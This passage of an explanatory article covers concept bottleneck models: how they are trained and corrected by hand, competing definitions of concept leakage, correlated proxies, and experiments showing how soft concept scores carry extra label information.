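# Concept leakage and correlated proxies in concept bottleneck models

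## How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts in two stages. It first scores a list of concepts that people have names for, and then predicts its answer from those scores alone. Given a photograph of a bird, a CBM might score "black wing" and "hooked beak" before it names the species. An ordinary image classifier predicts the species directly from pixels, and its internal numbers have no agreed meaning. With a CBM, a person can read the scores, see which ones affected the answer most, and change one that looks wrong.

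All of this depends on the "black wing" score reflecting whether the wings are black. In practice, the score can also carry information about the species or other concepts. Researchers call this leakage. The model may also base the score on a correlated proxy, which is something else that tends to accompany black wings.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the architecture its name and standard form. Face and animal recognition systems from 2009 had also predicted human-named attributes before the final answer, but networks trained directly on the final answer soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed a simple way to convert a modern network, which is to resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept and penalise the network during training when those units disagree with the true concept values. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in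 *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works, count two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% of the surveyed papers deal only with images.

### From photograph to species

The concept encoder, g, turns an image x into concept scores, and the label predictor, f, turns those scores into an answer. The whole model is therefore f(g(x)). The encoder is usually a large network, and its workings are as opaque as any other network's. The label predictor is usually small, most often a single linear layer. For each species, this layer multiplies each concept score by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

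Suppose a model has only two concepts and three species to choose from: a crow (black wings, straight beak), a cormorant (black wings, hooked beak) and a gull (pale wings, hooked beak). With scores running from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", this label predictor would do the job:

- crow = 2 × wing − 3 × beak + 1
- cormorant = 2 × wing + 3 × beak − 2
- gull = −2 × wing + 3 × beak

The label predictor chooses the species with the highest total. A bird with both features scores 3 as a cormorant, 1 as a gull and 0 as a crow. These weights are invented, but a real linear label predictor has the same form with more rows and columns. Anyone can see from the weights that a hooked beak counts against "crow".

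### Where the concepts and their labels come from

Training a CBM in the original way requires images labeled with both the right answer and the true value of every concept. For one of Koh and colleagues' two tasks, grading arthritis from 36,369 knee x-rays, radiologists had assessed ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing.

Their other task was bird identification, using a dataset known as CUB that has become one of the most widely used in the field. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr for *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk labelled each photograph for 312 binary attributes in 28 groups; the belly colour group, for example, has 15 attributes. The labels are noisy because each came from a single worker who was not a birding expert, and some workers would call a belly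 red where others called it rufous.

Koh and colleagues cleaned up the attribute labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they marked every crow as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left the 112 that later work commonly uses. As a result, all training birds of one species share identical concept labels, even when a bird's wings are out of sight. Caltech also warns that CUB's photographs overlap with ImageNet, a large image collection on which many networks are first trained. Koh and colleagues started from such a network, so their accuracy figures on CUB may be slightly too high.

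Labelling by hand is expensive, and many recent models do without it. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-3 list the most important features for recognising each class, then deleted phrases that were too long or too close to a class name or to one another. CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a text fits an image, replaced the human labeller. The researchers fitted a layer on top of an existing network so that each unit's activity across the training images tracked CLIP's scores for one phrase, and dropped the units that tracked poorly. On CUB this produced 211 concepts and 74.3% accuracy, against 76.7% for the ordinary network. Because no human labelled the images for concepts, a unit named "hooked beak" is only as reliable as CLIP's scores for that phrase.

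In this pipeline, Knab and colleagues distinguish choosing and defining the concepts from connecting each one to patterns in the data. Some newer methods reverse the usual order by finding recurring patterns first and then looking for names for them.

### Three ways to train

Training adjusts g and f to reduce two losses. The concept loss measures how far the concept scores fall from the true concept values. For a yes/no concept, this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the encoder gave to the correct answer. If the wing is black, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.2 gives about 1.61. The task loss likewise measures the error in the species prediction.

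Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them. In independent training, the encoder learns concepts from images while the label predictor learns species from the true concept values, and the two parts meet only at test time. Sequential training starts with the same encoder, freezes it, and trains the label predictor on the encoder's actual scores, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

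task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where λ is a number that the developer picks. As λ shrinks towards zero, the concepts stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary classifier. A very large λ approximates sequential training. For CUB the value was 0.01.

| Training | What the label predictor learns from | Species error on CUB | Concept error on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values | 24.0% | 3.4% |
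| Sequential | Scores from a frozen encoder | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | Scores from an encoder still in training | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | n/a |

Joint training closes most of the gap to the ordinary network, which Koh and colleagues attribute to its freedom to modify the concepts to suit the task. Species errors feed back into the encoder during joint training, so the encoder can shift its "black wing" score in whatever direction helps to name the bird, even if that makes the score less accurate. On the x-rays there was no such gap, since all three kinds of CBM did slightly better than the ordinary network. Knab and colleagues find no dominant training strategy among the models they surveyed.

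### Kinds of concept score

The encoder g can pass information to f in several forms. A hard score is a plain yes or no. A soft score is a probability or another real number, so the encoder can output 0.9 for a clearly black wing and 0.6 for one in shadow, where a hard score would turn both into "yes". Soft scores are easier to train, because small changes in the network produce small changes in the score, and they are much more common in the survey.

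Many models pass on the logit, the number ℓ that the encoder computes before converting it into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−ℓ). Logits have no upper or lower limit. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of about 2.2, and 0.5 to a logit of zero. Koh and colleagues used logits for sequential and joint training on CUB. When they switched the joint model to probabilities, its species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that the sigmoid made training harder.

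The richest option gives each concept a whole vector, a list of numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced the best-known version, the concept embedding model (CEM). For every image, a CEM computes two vectors per concept, one for the concept being present (c⁺) and one for its being absent (c⁻). A small scoring function reads both and outputs a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives the mixture

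p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

for each concept, all joined end to end. The user sees only p, while the label predictor works from the vectors. Both vectors depend on the image, so two crows with the same p for "black wing" can still send different numbers to the label predictor. This extra room is deliberate: it lets a CEM stay accurate when the concept list is too short for the task, as such lists often are.

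### Correcting the model by hand

An intervention sets a concept score by hand at test time, usually to its true value. Suppose a photograph shows a cormorant with glare across its bill, and the encoder outputs 0.9 for "black wing" and 0.2 for "hooked beak". With the weights above, the crow gets 2.2, the cormorant 0.4 and the gull −1.2, so the model predicts "crow". A birdwatcher sees that the beak score is wrong and sets it to 1. The label predictor runs again on the new scores, and the encoder doesn't change. Now the cormorant gets 2.8, the gull 1.2 and the crow −0.2. The prediction changes to "cormorant", and the birdwatcher can trace the change to the beak score.

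The correction procedure depends on the kind of score. A logit has no natural value for "yes", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of its values on the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". In a CEM, setting p to 1 replaces the mixture with c⁺ alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also randomly replaced each p with the true value a quarter of the time during training, and found that this made their models respond better to corrections. On CUB, researchers usually correct a whole group of concepts at once, because a person who can see the wing would name its colour rather than answer a separate question about each possible colour.

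Simulated corrections help a good deal. On the knee x-rays, replacing just two of the ten concepts with their true values cut the typical error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The independently trained model gained most when all the concepts were replaced, which makes sense because its label predictor had learned from true values. But a joint model trained on the x-rays with too small a λ got slightly worse when it received the true concepts. The choice of which concepts to correct also matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) report in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that well-chosen corrections can reduce task error more than ten times compared with the existing baseline, for the same number of corrections.

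An intervention changes the model's score for a concept but doesn't change anything in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the "swelling" score can still improve the predicted grade, because the prediction relies only on the correlation between swelling and arthritis.

The usual argument for CBMs is that users can see the reasons for a prediction in words they know, correct a mistaken reason, and ask what the model would have predicted had a concept been different. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) adds that an intervention can serve as a hint, as when a radiologist indicates a bone spur before the model has processed the x-ray.

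Most of the evidence for this comes from simulations in which the person never errs, so real users are a harder test. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. In the first, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. They got 76% right unaided, 81% when they saw the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, whether or not they could change them. The differences among the aided groups were not statistically significant. The concepts did help on emails that the model got wrong, where people who could see but not edit them got 68% right, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Across both studies, the benefits depended on the task feeling difficult, the concepts being easy to identify, and people using the controls. The experts in *The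 Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) used the controls to fix errors and try out changes, but reported giving the model's predictions little weight.

### Measuring information in bits

To ask how much a concept score reveals about a species, researchers use two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable A whose outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

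H(A) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since "heads" is nearly always the right guess.

Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

where H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, once B is known. Toss two fair coins separately and the second reveals nothing about the first, so I(A;B) = 0. Now toss only the first coin and lay the second beside it with the same face up. Anyone who sees the second coin knows the first, and I(A;B) = 1 bit. If the person laying down the second coin picks the wrong face one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and I(A;B) drops to 0.53. The measure is symmetric and takes no account of what caused what.

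The same arithmetic works for birds. If crows, cormorants and gulls are equally common, the species has an entropy of 1.58 bits. The true values of "hooked beak" and "black wing" each provide 0.92 bits about the species. Together they identify the species, which takes 1.58 bits, less than the sum of the two because the concepts overlap. Among these three species, only crows have straight beaks, and crows have black wings, so the true wing value carries about a quarter of a bit about the beak. A "black wing" score that exactly matched the true value would carry that much too, and only information beyond it counts as leakage.

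## What counts as leakage, and what does not

In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model correctly predicts "male" by encoding a basketball team's name in its "young" score. This is clearly leakage, because the team name helps the model predict the answer but has nothing to do with age. Other cases are harder to classify, and the published definitions of leakage differ on several of them.

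### A score that carries two facts

Suppose a CBM has one listed concept, C, and its images also differ in an unlisted feature, U. Each is present in half of the images, and knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The label Y is simply U. The encoder outputs a score for C, usually written Ĉ ("C-hat"):

| C | U (and so Y) | Score for C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
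| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Rounding the score at 0.5 always recovers C, so concept accuracy is 100%. C alone carries no information about Y (I(C;Y) = 0), and a predictor given only the true C would get half the labels right. But the four combinations of C and U have four different scores, so a predictor given the score can recover both U and C. I(Ĉ;Y) is therefore 1 bit, which is all the information there is about Y.

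How much of that bit reaches the answer depends on the label predictor. In order of increasing score, the labels are 0, 1, 0, 1. A linear label predictor can only apply a single cut-off to one score, which gets at most three of the four groups right, for 75% accuracy. For example, a cut-off between 0.8 and 0.9 misclassifies the images that score 0.2. A decision tree can cut the scale in three places and get 100%. If the developer first rounds the score to 0 or 1, the score no longer contains U and accuracy falls back to 50%.

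### Four definitions

One approach starts from a person who already knows the true value of every listed concept, and measures how much the model's scores would still add about the label. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C),

where C and Ĉ now stand for the whole list of concepts and the whole list of scores. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use the same quantity. In the four-value example, a person who knows C has 1 bit of uncertainty about Y, and a person who also sees the score has none, so the leakage is 1 bit. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's verbal definition covers only information that the model uses to predict the label, whereas their formula covers everything available in the scores. The single cut-off shows the difference,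 since a full bit is available and the model exploits only part of it.

A second approach takes the scores one at a time and compares each with its own concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, following earlier work, gives two inequalities. Concept-task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y),

so that the score for concept i carries more information about the label than the true concept does. Interconcept leakage occurs when

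I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)

for some other concept j. The two concepts have to be different, because no score can carry more information about Cᵢ than Cᵢ itself does. The four-value example has concept-task leakage, with 1 bit against 0. If a developer added U to the concept list, the same score for C would also have interconcept leakage.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage in accuracy, while the others use bits. It defines leakage as any amount by which the model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. In the example, that predictor is 50% accurate, so leakage is 50 percentage points with the decision tree and 25 with the single cut-off.

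They adapted this from *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023), which uses a predictor with no concepts as its baseline. That baseline suits tasks for which the listed concepts should be irrelevant. In one example, each image shows a white shape on a black background. The encoder learns to score shape and size, while the label depends only on whether the shape is nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. If the shape and size scores predict the label better than chance, they must carry information about position. With relevant concepts, the same baseline would count legitimate information as leakage, so Marconato and colleagues test only the scores whose concepts should be irrelevant.

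The strictest standard comes from Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They call a representation sufficient if it retains all the information about its concept, and minimal if it contains only that information. The usual concept loss rewards sufficiency alone. In the worst case, the representation of one concept could encode the entire image and still satisfy it. Their condition for minimality, which they also turn into a training goal, is

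I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) = 0,

where Zⱼ is the representation of concept j and X is the image. Among images with the same true value of the concept, the representation must not vary with anything else in the image. The four-value score fails by 1 bit, because it is sometimes 0.9 and sometimes 0.8 when C is present.

### Where the definitions disagree

The four definitions agree on the four-value example but disagree on the crow, cormorant and gull example from the previous section. Suppose the "black wing" score is 0.9 for crows, 0.8 for cormorants and 0.1 for gulls. This score carries the full 1.58 bits about the species, compared with 0.92 for the true wing value. It also carries 0.92 bits about the beak, compared with 0.25 for the true wing value. The score therefore has both concept-task and interconcept leakage, and it isn't minimal.

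Yet I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero here, because the true wing and beak values together identify the species. The accuracy surplus is also zero, because a predictor given the true concepts classifies every bird correctly. The same holds for any complete concept list, however much the individual scores mix concepts. The concept-by-concept inequalities are more useful to someone who wants to read or correct the "black wing" score on its own, because that person needs to know about the mixing.

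These inequalities have a blind spot of their own. For a single concept,

I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y) = I(Y;Ĉ|C) − I(Y;C|Ĉ).

The left side is the excess that signals concept-task leakage. The right side is the label information the score adds to the true concept, minus the label information in the true concept that the score loses. When rounding recovers the concept exactly, nothing is lost and the excess equals I(Y;Ĉ|C). Otherwise, the information lost can cancel the information added. Suppose the label recorded both C and U, and the score for C carried U and nothing about C. The excess would be 1 − 1 = 0, even though the score held one bit about the label that C does not contain.

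Accuracy can hide leakage in a similar way. A model that gains ten points of accuracy from leaked information but loses twelve through concept mistakes has no surplus. Leaked information also has no effect on accuracy if it makes the model more certain without changing its answer.

Of these standards, only minimality covers information irrelevant to both the label and the other concepts. Suppose U in the four-value example is the brightness of the photograph and the label is now C. The score still reveals the brightness, but this adds nothing about the label. Almudévar and colleagues object to such a score because a person who changes it, meaning to change only the concept, may also change the unrelated content. The objection matters little in this example because a label predictor with one cut-off at 0.5 would ignore the brightness.

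Researchers also disagree about side channels, the unnamed activations that some models pass to the label predictor alongside the concept scores. Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt them, arguing that a model with a side channel can legitimately beat the best predictor based on the true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga treats them as a representation that all the concepts share, and therefore as a possible source of both kinds of leakage.

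Comparing a model's scores for the named concepts with the true concepts misses any information that reaches the label without passing through those scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a concept-task leakage score of 0.0017 and an interconcept score of 0.0000 for an energy-based CBM. Both are near zero because that model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Low leakage in the concept scores is therefore not evidence that the predicted label depends on them.

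### Errors, correlations and proxies

A tumour's grade describes how abnormal its cells look under a microscope, and its stage describes how large it is and how far the cancer has spread. High-grade tumours are more often late-stage, but for most cancers doctors assess the two separately, and a small tumour that has not spread can still be high-grade. In a simplified, invented example, half of all patients have high-grade tumours, half have late-stage tumours, and grade and stage match in 80% of patients. The model predicts whether a patient receives a treatment that doctors give to every patient with a late-stage tumour and to no one else.

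A grade score that always equals the true grade carries 0.28 bits of information about the stage, the same amount as the true grade itself. **A real correlation between concepts** is therefore not leakage under any of the definitions. Nor does it make them the same concept. Marconato and colleagues point out that variables can be correlated through a common cause, such as biased sampling, and still be changed separately. One concept can also influence another, as the temperature of a piece of metal affects its colour.

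**An ordinary concept error** usually removes information. If the grade score is wrong for one patient in ten, and the mistakes are unrelated to stage, the score carries only 0.17 bits about the stage. It is less reliable but carries no extra information about the treatment. It may still fail the test of minimality, because if something in the image, such as a blurred patch, determines when the encoder makes a mistake, the score varies among tumours of the same grade.

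Errors can leak information when they follow a pattern. In the example with C and U, suppose the encoder outputs a hard "yes" for C only when both features are present. It is wrong about C in a quarter of the images, all of which lack U. The hard score then carries 0.31 bits of information about the label, and a predictor that uses it gets 75% right, compared with 50% using the true C. This is one way hard scores can leak. Makonnen and colleagues note that they do leak, though more weakly than soft scores.

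**A detector that relies on the wrong evidence** is a correlated proxy inside the encoder. The encoder might learn to judge the size and spread of the tumour and output the result as "grade", which would be right for 80% of patients. This proxy leaks because its score would carry 1 bit of information about the stage, while the true grade carries 0.28 bits.

The size of the leak depends on the concept list as well as the score. If stage is not on the list, the score provides 0.72 bits of information about the treatment beyond what the true grade provides. It also allows the treatment to be predicted with 100% accuracy, 20 points above the best predictor from the true grade. If stage is on the list, both gains are zero, because the true stage already determines the treatment. The concept-by-concept inequalities show leakage in both cases.

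A model can also rely on a proxy without any leakage. Suppose one hospital's laboratory marks every high-grade slide, and no others, with blue ink, and the encoder learns to detect the ink. On that hospital's data the score always equals the true grade, so there is no leakage under any of the definitions. At a hospital that doesn't use the ink, the score is useless. Finding this fault requires checking what the encoder responds to, or testing it on slides where the ink doesn't match the grade. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* (2025) examines the related question of whether concept detectors respond to the right part of the input.

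The ink is an example of a shortcut, an accidental pattern that a network learns in place of the intended one. Espinosa Zarlenga argues for distinguishing shortcuts from leakage, because all kinds of networks learn shortcuts and treating the two as one would obscure where they come from. Makonnen and colleagues describe leakage as a form of shortcut learning. But even on their view, a shortcut need not be leakage, and the ink example shows why the distinction is useful.

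**A label predictor that uses one true concept in place of a missing one** also relies on a correlated proxy, but it makes the substitution after the concept scores have been computed. If stage is unlisted and the grade score is perfect, the label predictor can recommend treatment for every high-grade tumour and be right 80% of the time. Nothing has leaked, because the score contains the same information as the true grade. The explanation is still misleading because it presents grade as the reason for a treatment that doctors choose by stage.

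Several true concepts can together determine a missing one exactly. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine a traveller who navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. Below the surface, the researchers measure both distances along a smaller sphere at the traveller's depth, so descending shortens both. The two distances always add up to half the circumference of that sphere, so the traveller can calculate depth from them even though depth is not on the list of concepts. A model that recovers depth this way from accurate distances does not leak. Parisini and colleagues treat the unexpected relation between the distances as a sign that the list is missing a concept.

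The table applies the four definitions to the tumour cases and to one additional case, in which the score also varies with the slide's brightness.

| Case | Adds label information to all true concepts | Excess information in one score | Accuracy surplus | Not minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score equals true grade, which correlates with stage | No | No | No | No |
| Image-dependent errors in grade, unrelated to stage | No | No | No | Yes |
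| "Grade" score tracks stage, stage unlisted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Grade" score tracks stage, stage listed | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Grade" score tracks ink that always matches grade | No | No | No | No |
| Grade score also varies with irrelevant brightness | No | No | No | Yes |
| True grade replaces unlisted stage in the label predictor | No | No | No | No |

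## How concept scores come to carry extra information

Two papers from 2021 drew attention to leakage. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues traced it to joint training, in which errors in the final answer change the concept scores. Soon afterwards, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found it even in encoders that had finished training before the label was used. Later work usually starts from these two papers. Espinosa Zarlenga, for example, builds on them but argues that such leakage is not always harmful.

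### What joint training rewards

Joint training minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept losses. In the four-value example from the previous section, the label is an unlisted feature U, and the score for C is 0.9 or 0.8 when C is present and 0.2 or 0.1 when it is absent. An encoder that output exactly 1 when C is present and 0 when it is absent would have a concept loss of zero, but the label predictor could then do no better than chance, for a task loss of 0.69. The four-value scores have an average concept loss of 0.16, and they let a flexible label predictor bring the task loss close to zero. The leaky scores therefore have the lower total loss for any λ below about 4. A larger λ doesn't solve the problem, because the encoder could use 0.99 and 0.98 in place of 0.9 and 0.8 (and 0.01 and 0.02 in place of 0.1 and 0.2), which would reduce the concept loss to less than a tenth of its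 previous value.

To test whether this happens in practice, Margeloiu and colleagues cut the list of concepts in the knee x-ray task from ten to one, repeating the test for each concept with λ set to 1. A model that predicts the arthritis grade using only that concept should do about as well as a predictor given the concept's true value. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the grade for two of the concepts and for the full list.

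| Model | Concept 3 only | Concept 10 only | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given true values | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The true value of concept 10 is among the least useful for predicting the grade. Yet the joint model did better with only that concept than with any other single concept, and almost as well as with all ten. The score labeled concept 10 was evidently an estimate of the grade. Across the ten concepts, the joint models' errors ran from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for predictions from the true values.

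Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only way to get a CBM that works as intended. They described the sequential models as similar to the predictor given true values, and the gap is much smaller. But the sequential models had lower error for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, as one would expect if their scores also leaked a little.

For the CUB bird dataset, the same researchers compared how much each concept mattered to a model's species predictions with how much it mattered to a predictor given the true concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the sequential model scored 0.47 and the joint model 0.24. The concepts that matter most to the joint model are therefore a poor guide to which ones distinguish the species.

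Mahinpei and colleagues found that joint training can also make the scores for listed concepts carry information about a concept missing from the list. They generated three independent numbers, x, y and z, and labelled each example by whether at least two were positive. The list contained only "x is positive" and "y is positive". When x and y have different signs, z determines the label, so a predictor given only the two listed concepts can't exceed 75% accuracy. The jointly trained CBM achieved over 90%. Each of its two scores predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means no information.) Even with all three concepts on the list, each score predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of about 0.65, although the three numbers were independent.

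### An encoder that never sees the label

The natural response to leakage is to train the encoder without the task label, as sequential training does. The encoder's loss then does not reward storing information about that label.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore false for every image. Their true values gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even, so a predictor given those values should get 50% accuracy.

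The encoder and label predictor were small networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. The researchers trained the encoder on the concepts, froze it, and then trained the label predictor on the encoder's two output probabilities. Together, the networks reached 69% accuracy on digits not used to train either one.

The encoder had learned to predict "no" for every image, but with more confidence for some digits than others. Its "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, the direction along which they vary most, and its "is a 5" score had a correlation of −0.67. An image's position along that direction alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy, so two scores that roughly track it are useful for the task regardless of which concepts they are named after.

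### Distance from the boundary

A soft concept score carries extra information because it records how far an input lies from the concept's decision boundary as well as which side it is on, and a yes/no concept needs only the side. The concept's logit is a weighted sum of the features that reach the encoder's last layer. It is zero on the boundary, where the encoder is undecided, and its magnitude grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The sigmoid preserves the order of the logits, so the score still reflects this distance.

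Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate this with four clusters of points on a plane:

| Centre of cluster | Concept | Label | Height | Score for the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

The concept is present in the upper two clusters, so its boundary is the horizontal axis and the score depends only on height. The last column gives the sigmoid of the height, assuming a weight of 1. From bottom to top, the labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, as in the four-value example. The scores in that example were designed to leak, but here they leak because the clusters were already at different heights and stayed apart when the encoder projected the points onto the direction that separates the concept.

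Knowing the true concept doesn't help predict the label here. With soft scores, Lockhart and colleagues predicted 85.6% of the labels correctly on average over 20 runs, and with hard scores, which are rounded to 0 or 1, they predicted 49.5%. When they marked the concept as absent from every point, as in the digit experiment, soft scores gave 98.1%. They also ran a version of the digit experiment with 3 and 4 as the concepts and a smaller encoder, and got 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones. When they put the 3s and 4s back, hard scores gave 59.6%, almost exactly what a predictor would get by knowing two digits out of ten and guessing the rest. Soft scores gave 64.2%, so they leaked in this more ordinary setting too, though less.

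### Several scores make a map

Two inputs that differ only in a direction parallel to a concept's boundary get the same score for that concept. A second concept usually has a boundary at a different angle, so its score reflects some of that difference. Each additional concept adds a coordinate, and together the scores give the input's position in a low-dimensional representation of the data. The label predictor can learn boundaries in this space that differ from those of the concepts.

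In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, each data point had two features and belonged to one of three mutually exclusive concepts. The line between the two labels cut across the concepts, so the true concepts predicted the label with only 74.5% accuracy. A sequentially trained CBM got 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the features directly. A plot of the CBM's concept scores showed the original arrangement of the points, only slightly bent. The encoder had passed most of the information in the features through to the scores, so the CBM's high accuracy does not show that the concepts explain the label well.

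Concept scores can carry extra information even when the concepts are meaningless. The next test used 500 images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, with randomly generated concepts. A concept counted as present if a randomly weighted sum of the image's 784 pixel values fell below a random threshold. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft scores | Difference (percentage points) |
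|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A network given the pixels directly got 99%. The true answers to a hundred arbitrary questions about an image carry some information about which digit it is, so the rise in the hard column is not necessarily leakage under the definitions in the previous section. The difference between the columns is a better guide to leakage, and it grows each time the list is extended. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, mistakenly reverse this finding and report that hard scores leak more than soft ones. Researchers have since seen a related effect with random words in vision-language models.

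Mahinpei and colleagues warn that if a score named "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, that is not by itself evidence that tremors and Parkinson's go together in the data. They also suggest checking the gap between soft and hard scores, since a large gap may mean that the concept list needs different or finer concepts. In their example, shoppers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. The concepts "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" do not help predict sales, because about half of each fruit sells, but "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple" predict them perfectly.

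### Keeping the doubt without the distance

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the distance, but it also removes the encoder's uncertainty, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset to show this, in which every point with label 0 comes from a region where the concept is impossible to determine. A soft score near 0.5 is therefore a good sign of label 0, and rounding the score loses this information.

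Their remedy uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training and repeats each prediction many times, with a new random choice of units switched off each time. Lockhart and colleagues round each prediction to yes or no and then average the results. The rounded predictions all agree for an input far from the boundary, whether its distance is 1 or 2, but are mixed for an input near the boundary.

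| Dataset | Hard | Soft | Average of hard votes | Average of soft votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters | 49.5% | 85.6% | 49.7% | 83.7% |
| Digits, with 3s and 4s removed | 50.5% | 67.3% | 50.2% | 64.9% |
| Concept unclear when the label is 0 | 51.9% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 99.3% |

Averaging the hard votes returned accuracy to chance on the first two datasets and kept most of the benefit of uncertainty on the third. The scores have to be converted to hard votes before averaging, because an average of soft scores still carries information about the distance.

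Whether the remedy removes leakage depends on how leakage is defined. On the third dataset, hard scores predict the label barely better than guessing, while the averaged votes predict it correctly 95.2% of the time. By the formula I(Y;Ĉ|C), that gain is leakage too, because the votes add a great deal of information about the label even when the true concept is known. Lockhart and colleagues treat the gain as legitimate because they think a concept score should be allowed to reflect uncertainty about its own concept. Their evidence is also limited to points on a plane and small images of digits, where a few random votes can capture most of that uncertainty.

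### What concept accuracy misses

This leakage may not show up in concept accuracy, which measures only whether a score is on the correct side of 0.5. The leaked information is in the differences among scores on the same side. In the experiment with x, y and z all listed, each score predicted its own concept almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999, but still carried information about the other two. Almudévar and colleagues point out that the concept loss doesn't penalise this.

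Better training on the concepts doesn't necessarily reduce leakage. It pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, but many models pass on logits, which spread them out again. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are nearly identical, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of six kinds of CBM on three image datasets. It finds that leakage affects how well a model uses concepts far more than how well it detects them, which would explain why a model can predict concepts almost perfectly and still do worse than expected on the task.

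### What the label predictor can extract

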